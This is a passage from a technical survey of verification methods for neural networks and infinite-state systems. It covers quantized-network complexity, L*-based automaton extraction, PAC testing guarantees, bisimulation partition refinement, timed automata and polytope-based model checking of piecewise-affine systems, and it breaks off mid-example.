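A quantized network computes with numbers of a few bits, often four to eight. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) define a layer that forms a weighted sum, divides it by a power of two and rounds down, then clips the result to the permitted range. They proved that verifying quantized feedforward networks, which process a single input without memory, is PSPACE-hard. The corresponding problem for feedforward ReLU networks with exact arithmetic is NP-complete, and most researchers believe that NP-complete problems are easier than PSPACE-hard ones.

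The proof starts from a logical formula in which some variables are quantified by "for all" and others by "there exists". The k "for all" variables have 2ᵏ combinations of values, so the proof builds a network whose numbers have 2ᵏ bits, one for each combination. The network's input encodes a choice of values for the "there exists" variables in every combination, and the specification checks the formula at all bit positions at once.

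Real hardware doesn't use numbers that wide. The reduction works only because the problem statement gives the width in binary, which stays short even when the width is enormous. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show that the earlier result depends on this encoding, and they write that the result is widely misunderstood. In their table, a linear specification consists of linear inequalities, while a bit-level specification can refer to individual bits.

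| Feedforward ReLU network | Linear specification | Bit-level specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational arithmetic | NP-complete | Not applicable |
| Weights already stored at the working width | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, fixed-point width given in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, floating-point format given in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

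The second row describes a network already installed on its hardware. That problem is in NP because running the network once is enough to check whether a proposed input violates the specification. Rounding therefore does not take the usual problem out of NP, and the PSPACE result has little relevance to ordinary quantized feedforward networks.

A recurrent network is different because a violation may require an extremely long input. The nearest recent result concerns state space models, which are sequence models that update their hidden state linearly and apply non-linear functions only to the output of each layer. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) examines the problem of deciding whether such a model accepts any word. The problem is undecidable with unlimited precision, and remains so if the number of bits grows only with the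 logarithm of the input length. With a constant number of bits, it is decidable, and it is PSPACE-complete for models that can scale each component of the state by an input-dependent amount.

By similar reasoning, verifying a recurrent ReLU network with fixed-width numbers is in PSPACE, because an algorithm that guesses inputs one at a time needs to store only the current state and a step counter. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because these networks can simulate digital circuits. If a and b are 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and ReLU(1 − a) computes "not a". Verifying these networks therefore has the same worst-case complexity as verifying hardware. Hardware verifiers often succeed despite that complexity, so it cannot be used to predict how well they would work on networks.

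Henzinger and colleagues provide some practical evidence, though again for a feedforward network, one that classifies handwritten digits with 52,650 parameters and 6-bit numbers. They translated the network into a bit-level formula and used a solver to check whether changing each pixel by at most ε could change the classification. Their new encoding first computes the range of values each unit can take, which often shows that clipping never occurs or always does, and then removes the impossible cases.

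| Largest change per pixel, ε | Solved with the earlier encoding | Solved with the new encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

The improvement is large, but even the new encoding left almost half the cases unsolved at ε = 4. For a recurrent network, the formula would also need a copy of the update for every time step, as in bounded model checking. Methods designed for exact ReLU networks do not transfer easily to rounded arithmetic, because they rely on ReLU having two straight pieces. Rounding turns ReLU into a staircase whose number of steps is exponential in the number of bits.

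### Proofs about real numbers and rounded arithmetic

A property proved for real numbers may fail when the network's arithmetic is rounded. Henzinger and colleagues describe two results that show this. Jia and Rinard found inputs that fooled the floating-point version of a network after a verifier had proved the idealized version robust. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner built a network that satisfies or violates its specification depending on the number of bits, and observed similar discrepancies in networks used in practice.

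The doubling machine has the same problem. With real numbers, the clip version reaches 0.5 after 19 steps when it starts at 0.000001. The 16-bit version rounds this starting value to zero and stays there forever, so the liveness property fails for the program even though it holds for the mathematical machine that the program implements.

A proof therefore has to specify the arithmetic it covers. A verifier can model every rounding operation, which has the drawback described above, or prove the property for real numbers with a margin larger than the total rounding error. The second approach is harder for a recurrent network than for a feedforward one because a recurrent network feeds each rounded state into the next step, so errors can grow.

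### Learning an automaton with L*

The other way to obtain a finite machine is to ignore the hidden state and learn the machine from the network's behaviour. Here the network classifies finite words over a finite alphabet, so temperature readings would first have to be sorted into finitely many bands. The network's language is the set of words it accepts. The property is also a language, and the network satisfies it if every word the network accepts belongs to the property. "Eventually" now means "before the word ends", because the words are finite.

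A network with infinitely many hidden states can accept a very simple language. Suppose the network h′ = ReLU(h/2 + x/2) accepts a word if h ends at 0.5 or more. The last input is the first binary digit of h, so the network accepts exactly the words that end in 1, and a two-state automaton can recognise them. If the threshold were 1/√2 instead, no finite automaton could recognise the language, because the binary expansion of 1/√2 never settles into a repeating pattern.

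Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an automaton using two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the target language contains a particular word. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton, called the hypothesis, accepts exactly the target language. If it does not, the answer includes a word on which the two differ.

*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) illustrates the L* algorithm with the language (ab)*, which consists of the empty word, ab, abab and so on. L* first checks whether the empty word, a and b are in the language, and finds that only the empty word is. It then checks aa and ab. At this point L* treats a and b as the same state, because neither is in the language. The resulting two-state hypothesis wrongly accepts bb, which is not in the language.

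This counterexample shows that a and b must be different states, because adding b to the first gives a word in the language and adding b to the second does not. L* records this by adding a column to its table:

| Word so far | In the language | In the language after adding b | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Yes | No | Start |
| a | No | Yes | Needs b next |
| b | No | No | Beyond repair |
| bb | No | No | Beyond repair |

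The three distinct rows correspond to the three states of the correct automaton. In general, if a finite automaton for the language exists and the answers are correct, L* finds the smallest one in a polynomial number of steps. If no such automaton exists, L* can keep producing larger hypotheses forever.

### Comparing a hypothesis with the network

A recurrent network can answer a membership query by classifying the word. Equivalence queries are the difficult part, because they concern infinitely many words.

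Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, answer them by building a second approximation from the hidden states. Earlier methods divided the range of every unit into a fixed number of intervals. This works for a handful of units, but with 128 units even two intervals each would give 2¹²⁸ cells. Weiss and colleagues start with a single cell that contains every hidden state, and divide it only when necessary. Their method explores the cells and the L* hypothesis side by side and looks for two kinds of conflict:

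- The network and the hypothesis classify a word differently. This word is a counterexample, and L* uses it to correct the hypothesis.
- Two words lead to the same cell but to different states of the hypothesis. The method finds an ending on which those two states differ, adds it to both words and runs them through the network. Either the hypothesis is wrong about one of the words, which gives a counterexample, or the cell combines hidden states that behave differently. In the second case, the method divides the cell in two.

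Every counterexample is real, because the method checks it on the network. It found misclassified words even for networks with perfect accuracy on their training and test data. When the two approximations agree, the network may still differ from both, because the method follows only one hidden state from each cell and can miss how the other states in the cell behave. For some networks the process also takes a long time and produces automata with more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues set a limit on time or size and use the last hypothesis.

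Model checking such an automaton does not settle whether the network has the property, because the network may violate a property that the automaton satisfies or satisfy one that it violates. Mayr and colleagues encountered the second problem with a network trained on the behaviour of a cruise controller. They extracted four automata at the loosest setting, and three violated the requirement that braking not occur before the driver has pressed the accelerator. They then generated two million sequences and found none that confirmed such a violation on the network.

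### Using the property to guide the learning

If the aim is to check one property, there is no need to learn the whole network accurately. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, check every hypothesis as soon as L* proposes it:

1. L* asks membership queries until it has a hypothesis H.
2. A model checker looks for a word that H accepts and the property forbids.
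3. If it finds one, the network classifies the word. If the network also accepts it, the property is false and the algorithm stops. Otherwise H was wrong, and L* uses the word to correct it.
4. If H satisfies the property, the algorithm draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. If it finds one, L* uses the word to correct H. If not, the algorithm reports that the property holds.

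The last step is enough for a statistical guarantee. If H accepts nearly all the words that the network accepts, and every word that H accepts satisfies the property, then nearly all the words that the network accepts satisfy the property.

To test the method, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states and trained an LSTM network to imitate each one. They derived 138 specifications from the automata, so that any violation by a network would be a learning error. They compared their method with random testing and with extracting a complete automaton before checking it, and allowed ten minutes per run.

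| Method | Average time | Specifications with a violation found | Average counterexample length | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method was the fastest, and its final automata had 26 states on average, compared with 319 for full extraction. But random testing found 13 more violations than the property-directed method, which therefore either passed a faulty network or ran out of time on at least 13 specifications.

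Its counterexamples are more informative, though, because they are ten times shorter than those from random testing and the learned automaton can show how to extend them. In one case the counterexample was abcee, and the automaton had a loop labelled abce. The network wrongly accepted every word made of one to a hundred repetitions of abce followed by e. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found repeating errors of this kind for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

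*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, also gives detailed results for seven networks that recognise chains of contact between people, such as hospital staff or pupils. The networks had an average accuracy of about 99%, yet all seven accepted chains that included contacts absent from the data. The property-directed method took 0.41 seconds on average and needed a hypothesis with only two states. Checking by first extracting an automaton took 656 seconds. Random testing was nearly as fast, at 0.48 seconds, so the property-directed method's speed advantage depends on how common the errors are.

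### Learning only the violations

Mayr and colleagues extend this idea by using L* to learn the set of violations directly. To answer a membership query, their program checks whether the network accepts the word and the property forbids it. The property can be any program that classifies words, not just an automaton or an LTL formula.

If the learned automaton accepts any sequence, the property is false, because L* creates an accepting state only after a membership query has returned "yes", and the queried sequence is a real violation. If the learned language is empty and passes a random test, the result is a statistical guarantee that violations are rare. Mayr and colleagues limit the size of the automaton and the length of the queries so that the process ends.

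One of the networks that Mayr and colleagues checked had learned to recognise normal system logs. On a test set of 33,600 logs, it never classified an abnormal log as normal. Twelve of the 29 symbols in the data had occurred only in abnormal logs, so they checked that the network would reject any log containing one. Every run of the check found such a log that the network accepted, on average within six seconds. The test set had not exposed this error because it contained only logs that the system had actually produced.

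The method can also miss violations. Another network learned to recognise correctly nested round and square brackets with 99.6% accuracy. Mayr and colleagues checked it five times at each setting. One run at each setting found a violation, but other runs finished without finding any. Those passes are consistent with the guarantee, which allows a small proportion of violations.

### What a pass guarantees

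A pass is a "probably approximately correct" result with two parameters. The error parameter ε is the largest acceptable probability that a random word violates the property. The confidence parameter δ is the largest acceptable probability that the test passes a network whose error is greater than ε.

The sample size follows from a short calculation. If the true error is at least ε, the probability that m independent random words all miss it is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough to choose

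m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(1/δ)

With both parameters at 0.01, this gives 100 × 4.605, or 461 words.

A learning algorithm may need many such tests before one passes, and each test adds to the chance of a wrong pass. Angluin makes each test stricter than the one before, so that the total probability of a wrong pass stays below δ. Khmelnitsky and colleagues adopt this rule, which requires 530 words for the first test and about 69 more for each later one. They also give a general formula for random testing, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), which requires 26,492 words. It needs more words because it estimates the error rate to within ε, whatever the rate is, while Angluin's rule only has to rule out rates above ε when no violation has appeared.

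None of these numbers depends on the size of the network. This is a considerable advantage over the exact methods, but the guarantee is weaker because it applies only to the distribution from which the test draws its words. Suppose the test builds each word from random letters and has a 0.1 probability of stopping before each letter, including the first. The average word then has nine letters, and only about one in 38,000 has a hundred or more. A network that violates the property on all of these long words, and on no others, would still pass the first test, which uses 530 words, about 99% of the time.

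The choice of distribution also affects how many errors a method finds in practice. Khmelnitsky and colleagues ran the property-directed method on the same 138 specifications with three ways of choosing words, and found violations of 109, 94 and 30 specifications.

A network can also pass because it rejects nearly all random words. Mayr and colleagues checked whether a network for DNA sequences accepts only those with the TATA-box pattern, and found no violation in about 106,000 random sequences. This shows that the network rarely accepts a random sequence that lacks the pattern. Random sampling would hardly ever produce a real sequence that resembles the training data but lacks the pattern, so the check does not show whether the network would reject one.

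The difference between a proof and a statistical pass is especially important for the control rod. With ε = 0.01, a network that passes may still violate the requirement on up to one in a hundred random temperature sequences, and an attacker would look for those sequences.

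## Grouping infinitely many states into finitely many regions

A learned automaton only approximates a network, so a property can hold for the automaton and fail for the network. Another way to obtain a finite machine is to divide the original machine's states into finitely many regions and treat each region as one state. If the transitions between regions are calculated exactly from the update rule, a proof for the finite machine also holds for the original machine.

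### The quotient and what it proves

A partition divides the state space into non-overlapping regions that together cover it. All states in a region must share the same label. The quotient is a machine with one state for each region and a transition from region X to region Y whenever some state in X can step to a state in Y.

Suppose the only label for the clip version of the doubling machine records whether h is at least 0.5. Cutting the state space at 0 and 0.5 gives three regions:

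| Region | Values of h | Successors in the quotient |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −1 to 0, including 0 | Low |
| Middle | Above 0 and below 0.5 | Middle, High |
| High | 0.5 to 1 | High |

The region High has no transition to another region, so the quotient satisfies "once h is at least 0.5, it stays at least 0.5". The machine must satisfy this too, because replacing each state in a run of the machine by its region gives a run of the quotient with the same labels. The quotient therefore produces every sequence of labels that the machine can produce, so a formula that holds for all of the quotient's sequences also holds for the machine.

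The quotient is said to simulate the machine because it can match every step the machine takes. Yordanov and Belta (2010), in *Formal Analysis of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, use this simulation relation to carry LTL results from a finite quotient to an infinite system.

The quotient may also have runs that the machine does not. For example, it can stay in Middle forever, which violates "h eventually reaches 0.5". This counterexample is spurious, because every positive h keeps doubling until it reaches 0.5. The quotient can also stay in Low forever, and that counterexample is real. The verifier cannot determine from the quotient alone which counterexample is real.

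### When the quotient is exact

The loop at Middle comes from the states in Middle below 0.25, which are still below 0.5 after one step. The transition to High comes from the other states in Middle. The quotient has both transitions from Middle, although each state in the region can take only one.

A partition is a bisimulation if, whenever one state in a region X can step into a region Y, every state in X can too. In terms of Pre, this means that for all regions X and Y, X lies either entirely inside Pre(Y) or entirely outside it.

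Every run of the quotient then corresponds to a real run of the machine. Suppose the quotient moves through regions R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, and choose any state in R₀. Some state in R₀ can step into R₁, so the chosen state can too. The state it reaches can step into R₂ for the same reason, and so on for each later region. The machine and the quotient therefore produce the same sequences of labels, so an LTL formula holds in one if and only if it holds in the other, and every counterexample found in the quotient corresponds to a real run. The equivalence also holds for CTL and modal µ-calculus formulas.

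### Partition refinement

The definition leads directly to an algorithm for finding a bisimulation:

1. Start with one region for each label.
2. Look for regions X and Y such that X is partly inside Pre(Y) and partly outside it.
3. Replace X by two regions, X ∩ Pre(Y) and X \ Pre(Y).
4. Repeat until there is no such pair.

*Symbolic Models and Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* (Pola and Di Benedetto, 2012) gives an example on which this works. The state is a number from −3 up to but not including 3. The machine adds 1 to a negative number and subtracts 1 from any other. The labels "negative" and "not negative" give two starting regions. The machine can reach the second region in one step only from [−1, 0) and [1, 3), so both regions split, giving [−3, −1), [−1, 0), [0, 1) and [1, 3). Only the halves of the outer regions nearer to zero can step into the inner regions, so each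 outer region splits in two. This produces six intervals of length 1. Each of them moves as a whole into another, so the algorithm stops.

If the algorithm stops, it returns the coarsest bisimulation that respects the labels, the one with the fewest regions. The result is a bisimulation because no pair remains to split. It is the coarsest because the algorithm separates two states only if one can make a move that the other cannot match, and no bisimulation puts such states in the same region. Henzinger, Majumdar and Raskin prove in *A Classification of Symbolic Transition Systems* that a version of this procedure stops exactly when a finite bisimulation exists.

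A system whose values have an infinite range can still have finitely many regions. Henzinger, Majumdar and Raskin examine a protocol in which two processes take numbered tickets to use a shared resource. The numbers can grow without limit, but the protocol's behaviour depends only on whether each number is zero and which of the two is smaller. Combining these conditions with the three positions each process can be in gives at most 72 regions.

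On the doubling machine the algorithm never stops, because it keeps splitting the states below 0.5, at 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The fixpoint method produced the same endless series of boundaries. No algorithm can find a finite quotient that satisfies exactly the same LTL formulas as the machine, because states in different intervals take different numbers of steps to reach 0.5, and LTL can express that difference with the "next" operator.

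Stopping the refinement early still gives useful results, because every intermediate quotient simulates the machine. After nine splits, the quotient is enough to prove that h eventually reaches 0.5 from every start of 0.001 or more. Yordanov and Belta therefore run a model checker after each round of refinement and collect the starting states for which it has proved the formula.

Excluding the states that cause the trouble can also help. If h always starts at 0.001 or more, it never falls below that value, and the refinement ends with ten regions. *Finite Bisimulations for Switched Linear Systems* (Aydin Gol, Ding and colleagues, 2012) uses a similar idea for systems that switch between several stable linear rules. All runs of these systems approach the origin, so the analysis ends when a run enters a chosen set around it. The algorithm then finds a finite bisimulation of the remaining states.

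### Ignoring the number of steps

A third possibility is to give up the "next" operator. *Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer, 2024) looks for partitions in which all states in a region lead to the same next region, though not necessarily in the same number of steps. For a deterministic machine, such a partition preserves every LTL formula that does not use "next".

Low, Middle and High already have this property. Every run from Middle goes to High after finitely many steps, so the new quotient omits the loop at Middle. In this quotient, the liveness property holds from Middle and High and fails from Low, which is the exact answer. A ranking function justifies removing the loop. Here it is the number of steps left before h reaches 0.5, which falls with every step inside Middle.

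Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer find both the partition and the ranking functions by guessing and checking. Their method fits a decision tree, and a ranking function for each region, to a sample of states. A solver then searches the whole state space for a state that breaks the conditions. If it finds one, the method adds it to the sample and fits again. In one example, a program takes two integers and repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger until they are equal. For unequal starting numbers, the method found that the program terminates if both are positive and runs forever otherwise.

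*Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to machines with several successors per state, provided that one fixed number bounds the successors of every state. A network meets this condition if it reads symbols from a finite alphabet, but not if it reads real numbers. In experiments on software, protocols and robots, the extended method performed about as well as mature tools on LTL and better on branching-time logics such as CTL. It can still fail to finish, because even these looser partitions may have infinitely many regions.

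### Timed automata

In *A theory of timed automata*, Alur and Dill (1994) identified a large class of infinite-state machines that always have a finite quotient. A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with a finite number of real-valued clocks, which all run at the same speed. A transition can compare clocks with constants and reset some of them to zero. In *Model Checking Real-Time Systems*, Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues give the example of a computer mouse. The first press resets a clock x. If a second press comes before x reaches 300 milliseconds, the result is a double click; otherwise, it is a single click.

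A full state consists of the automaton's current location and the values of its clocks, so there are uncountably many states. Each can have uncountably many successors, because the automaton can wait for any length of time before its next transition.

#### Clock regions

For each clock x, let cₓ be the largest constant with which the automaton compares it. After multiplying all constants by a common denominator if necessary, we can assume that they are whole numbers. Two sets of clock values belong to the same region if they meet three conditions:

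- Each clock has the same integer part in both, or is above cₓ in both.
- Among the clocks that are not above their largest constant, the fractional parts come in the same order.
- Among those clocks, the same ones have a fractional part of zero.

The clocks' integer parts, and whether each fractional part is zero, determine which comparisons are true now. The order of the fractional parts determines which clock will reach a whole number next. Once a clock has passed the largest constant it is compared with, its exact value no longer affects any comparison.

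Alur and Dill illustrate this with two clocks, x with largest constant 2 and y with largest constant 1. Plotting x against y gives 28 regions:

| | y = 0 | 0 < y < 1 | y = 1 | y > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | Point | Segment | Point | Segment |
| 0 < x < 1 | Segment | Two triangles and the diagonal between them | Segment | Open area |
| x = 1 | Point | Segment | Point | Segment |
| 1 < x < 2 | Segment | Two triangles and the diagonal between them | Segment | Open area |
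| x = 2 | Point | Segment | Point | Segment |
| x > 2 | Segment | Open area | Segment | Open area |

Each of the two cells with triangles is split into three regions, where the fractional part of y is less than, equal to or greater than that of x. Every other cell is a single region. The regions are 6 points, 14 segments (some unbounded) and 8 open areas, including the triangles.

For n clocks, the number of regions is at most

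n! · 2ⁿ · ∏ₓ (2cₓ + 2)

The product counts the possible ranges for the individual clocks, n! counts the orders of their fractional parts, and 2ⁿ allows for ties between neighbours in that order and for fractional parts of zero. The bound is loose, giving 192 regions for the example, and it grows quickly. For ten clocks with largest constant 10, it is about 10²³.

#### The region automaton

As time passes, the clock values move diagonally through the plot. Starting from x = 1.6 and y = 0.3, x reaches 2 and passes it, then y reaches 1 and passes it. Every other point in the same triangle goes through the same regions in the same order, though it may spend a different amount of time in each.

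Alur and Dill use this to build a finite machine, the region automaton, whose states are pairs of a location and a clock region. To find the successors of a pair, the algorithm goes through the regions that waiting can lead to, checks which transitions the timed automaton can take from each, and applies their resets. The regions form a bisimulation if we ignore the exact length of each wait. We can still express a deadline by adding a clock that measures it.

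The region automaton can have runs in which infinitely many steps take a finite amount of time. Alur and Dill exclude these runs by requiring that each clock be either at zero or above its largest constant infinitely often.

An automaton-based search of this finite machine is sound and complete for the original timed automaton, even though the original branches infinitely. Timed automata are therefore a counterexample to Aoshima and Usui's general claim that infinite branching prevents such a search. Deciding whether a timed automaton can reach a given location is PSPACE-complete, as is LTL model checking of hardware.

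Clock regions are too fine in practice, and Bouyer and colleagues explain that tools tend to use zones instead, each of which can combine many regions. The tool *TEMPORA* (2025) checks liveness on a graph of zones made finite by merging zones that simulate each other.

The construction depends on how simply clocks move. Waiting shifts all clocks by the same amount and a reset sets a clock to zero, so Pre never requires boundaries outside the original grid and its diagonals. The doubling machine, by contrast, creates a new boundary in every round of refinement. Small changes to the clocks are enough to lose the guarantee. Bouyer and colleagues report that reachability can become undecidable if a transition may add 1 to a clock or compare a sum such as x + y with a constant. A recurrent network computes weighted sums at every step.

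### Five requirements

A machine must meet five requirements for partition refinement to work. *Discrete abstractions of hybrid systems for verification* (Pappas, 2003) gives a similar list for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete jumps.

1. **A finite starting partition.** The property must refer to finitely many labels, each of which corresponds to a set that the algorithm can represent.
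2. **A computable Pre.** There must be a procedure that calculates Pre(Y) from a description of Y. The definition of Pre says that "there exists" a successor in Y, and the procedure has to turn this into a direct condition on the current state. Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer avoid this step in their method because it is expensive.
3. **A class of sets closed under Pre and Boolean operations.** Pre(Y), X ∩ Pre(Y) and X \ Pre(Y) must be sets of the same kind as X and Y, since the next round will use them as input.
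4. **A decidable emptiness test.** The algorithm splits X only if both parts contain at least one state, so it must be able to determine whether a description has any solutions.
5. **Termination.** The splitting must end after finitely many rounds.

Timed automata meet all five requirements. The clip version of the doubling machine meets the first four if the class consists of finite unions of intervals, but it fails the fifth.

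The third and fourth requirements can conflict. Testing whether a single interval is empty is trivial, but removing the middle of an interval leaves two pieces, so the class of single intervals is not closed. A larger class can be closed, but the more sets a class can describe, the harder it may be to tell whether a given description represents the empty set.

The fifth requirement is stricter than LTL alone needs. In a rectangular automaton, the speed of each variable can vary between fixed limits. Henzinger, Majumdar and Raskin point to one with two variables in which no two different states are bisimilar, so refinement never ends. But rectangular automata have only finitely many groups of states that produce the same sequences of labels, which is enough to make LTL decidable. This weaker condition does not help with the doubling machine, which is deterministic. In a deterministic machine,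 two states that produce the same sequence of labels are bisimilar, because their successors also produce the same sequence.

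## Model checking piecewise-affine systems with polytopes

Finite unions of intervals were enough for partition refinement on the doubling machine, which is one-dimensional. In several dimensions, finite unions of polytopes are enough if the machine is piecewise affine.

### The machine as a transition system

A discrete-time piecewise-affine system has a state x in n-dimensional space and finitely many modes. Mode i consists of a polytope Xᵢ, a matrix Aᵢ and a vector bᵢ, and the update rule is

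x′ = Aᵢx + bᵢ if x lies in Xᵢ

The polytopes do not overlap, and together they fill a larger polytope X. Yordanov and Belta embed this system in an infinite transition system whose states are points. The update rule gives each point's successor, and each point is labelled with the number of the polytope that contains it. An LTL formula can then express, for example, that the system eventually reaches X₃. To use another linear condition in a formula, such as x₁ + x₂ < 5, one can cut the polytopes along the line x₁ + x₂ = 5 and give each piece the map of its original polytope. Points outside X are labelled "Out" and map to themselves, so every state has a successor and a formula can express that the system never leaves X.

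Yordanov and Belta use open polytopes, which exclude their boundaries, so the analysis ignores any run that lands exactly on a boundary. They consider this harmless because boundaries have zero volume and no real device could detect exact equality. But it would matter for the clip version of the doubling machine, which sends every h above 0.5 to the boundary point 1. Their exact method excludes maps that flatten a whole region like this, because it assumes that the matrices are invertible.

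Belta's lecture slides, *Formal Verification and Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, list several classes of system that are equivalent to piecewise-affine systems under mild assumptions. Mixed logical dynamical systems combine linear rules with yes/no variables. Linear complementarity systems contain pairs of non-negative variables, and at least one variable in each pair must be zero. Max-min-plus-scaling systems build their update rule from maxima, minima, sums and multiplication by constants. Piecewise-affine systems can also approximate non-linear ones as closely as desired, but a proof about the approximation applies to the original system only if it accounts for the approximation error.

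### Calculating with polytopes

The first requirement, a finite starting partition, is met by definition, since the system has finitely many modes and a formula mentions finitely many linear conditions. The other three requirements that concern calculation are a computable Pre, a class of sets closed under the operations, and a test for whether a set is empty.

A polytope can be written as a list of inequalities, Hx ≤ h, with one row for each face. To find the points of mode i that step into it, we replace x by Aᵢx + bᵢ:

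Xᵢ ∩ Pre(P) = {x in Xᵢ : H(Aᵢx + bᵢ) ≤ h}

These are again linear inequalities in x, so the result is a polytope. For example, suppose a mode has the rule x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ and x₂′ = x₂/2, and P is the square in which both coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The current state must then satisfy 0 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2. These inequalities describe a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 2) and (−2, 2), and we keep the part that lies in Xᵢ. The complete Pre of P is the union of these sets over all modes, so it has at most one polytope per mode.

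The intersection of two polytopes is defined by combining their lists of inequalities. The difference X \ P may not be a single polytope, but it is a finite union of them. Each piece contains the points of X that violate one inequality of P and satisfy all the earlier ones in the list. For example, removing a small square from the middle of a larger one this way leaves four pieces.

We can test whether a polytope is empty by looking for the largest ball that fits inside it. If one of the polytope's inequalities is a·x ≤ c, a ball with centre x and radius r satisfies it when a·x + r‖a‖ ≤ c, where ‖a‖ is the length of a. This condition is linear in x and r, so we can find the largest r with a single linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. If the largest r is positive, the open polytope contains points, and r is also a measure of its size.

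A polytope can also be described by its corners. This description is convenient for computing Post, because the image of a polytope under an affine map is the convex hull of the images of its corners. But converting between the two descriptions can take a lot of computation. For example, a cube in 20 dimensions has 40 faces and 1,048,576 corners.

Keeping the boundaries requires extra care. *Formal Abstraction of Linear Systems via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions* (Ding, Lazar and Belta, 2012) allows polytopes with some faces missing, and shows how to compute their Pre by treating the polytope and the missing faces separately.

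Belta's slides sum up the situation for piecewise-affine systems with invertible matrices as "Everything is computable!" Only termination is missing.

### Refining only the undecided regions

Since the bisimulation algorithm may never finish, Yordanov and Belta combine it with model checking and aim for the largest set of starting states from which a formula φ holds. The algorithm works as follows:

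1. **Build the quotient.** Start with one region for each polytope, and add a transition from X to Y if X ∩ Pre(Y) is not empty.
2. **Check φ from every region.** If all the quotient's runs from a region satisfy φ, put the region in the set Yes.
3. **Check the negation of φ from every region.** If all the quotient's runs from a region violate φ, put the region in the set No.
4. **List the regions to split.** These are the regions in neither set that are still large enough. If there are none, return Yes and No.
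5. **Split each listed region X.** For each successor Y, separate the points of X that can step into Y from those that cannot.
6. **Update the transitions and check the new regions.** Add them to Yes or No where possible, and return to step 4.

The algorithm checks φ and its negation separately because a region can fail both checks. This happens when some of the quotient's runs from the region satisfy φ and others violate it. The violating runs may be spurious, or the region may contain some points whose trajectories satisfy φ and others whose trajectories violate it. Splitting the region helps in both cases.

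A region in Yes or No never needs splitting again. The quotient includes every run of the real system, so if all the quotient's runs from a region satisfy the formula, or all violate it, the same is true of the real runs from every point in that region. The bisimulation algorithm would keep splitting such a region if its points had different successors, even though this could not change the answer.

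Step 5 is simple if the parameters are fixed and no run leaves X. Each point then has exactly one successor, so the sets X ∩ Pre(Y) for different successors Y do not overlap, and together they fill X. The algorithm needs only intersections, every region remains a single polytope, and a region with k successors splits into at most k pieces. If points can have several successors, the region can split into up to 2ᵏ pieces, one for each possible combination of successors.

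The 2007 version by Yordanov and colleagues includes a test for whether the refinement is complete. In a deterministic system, a partition is a bisimulation exactly when each region has only one successor, because a bisimulation requires all points in a region to step into the same region.

### An example that terminates

Consider a one-dimensional system on the interval from 0 up to but not including 4:

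x′ = x/2 + 1/4 if x < 1
x′ = x/2 if x ≥ 1

The property to check is "eventually always below 1". The starting regions are Low, [0, 1), and High, [1, 4).

The first rule maps Low to the interval from 0.25 up to 0.75, which lies inside Low. The second maps High to the interval from 0.5 up to 2, which overlaps both regions. Low can therefore transition only to itself, while High can transition to either region.

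From Low, every run of the quotient satisfies the property, so Low goes into Yes. From High, one run stays in High for ever and violates the property, while another moves to Low and satisfies it. High is therefore undecided, and the algorithm splits it. A point of High steps into Low if x/2 < 1, so the boundary is at 2:

| Region | Values of x | Values after one step | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
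| Low | 0 up to 1 | 0.25 up to 0.75 | Low |
| Near | 1 up to 2 | 0.5 up to 1 | Low |
| Far | 2 up to 4 | 1 up to 2 | Near |

Each region now has one successor, so the partition is a bisimulation. The only run from Far goes to Near, then to Low, and stays there. All three regions belong to Yes, which proves the property for every starting state. The infinitely many real runs approach 0.5, generally without reaching it. The regions do not have to capture this because the property does not depend on it.

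### The minimum region size

To prevent endless splitting, Yordanov and Belta split a region only if the largest ball that fits inside it has a radius greater than a chosen limit ε. In one dimension, this radius is half the length of the interval. If we check the clip version of the doubling machine for the property "h eventually reaches 0.5", with Low, Middle and High as the starting regions, the undecided interval next to zero halves in every round. With ε = 0.001, the splitting stops at the interval from 0 to 1/512, and only the positive states in that interval remain undecided.

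The result is then a subset of the starting states from which the formula holds. Every state in Yes satisfies the formula and every state in No violates it, but the method does not determine whether states in the remaining regions satisfy it. A smaller ε can enlarge both sets but requires more computation.

Yordanov and Belta state that the limit guarantees termination. It usually works, because repeated splitting tends to make undecided regions smaller, but there are exceptions. Suppose X is the square in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and the only mode rotates each point by about 53 degrees around the centre:

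x₁′ = 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂
x₂′ = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂

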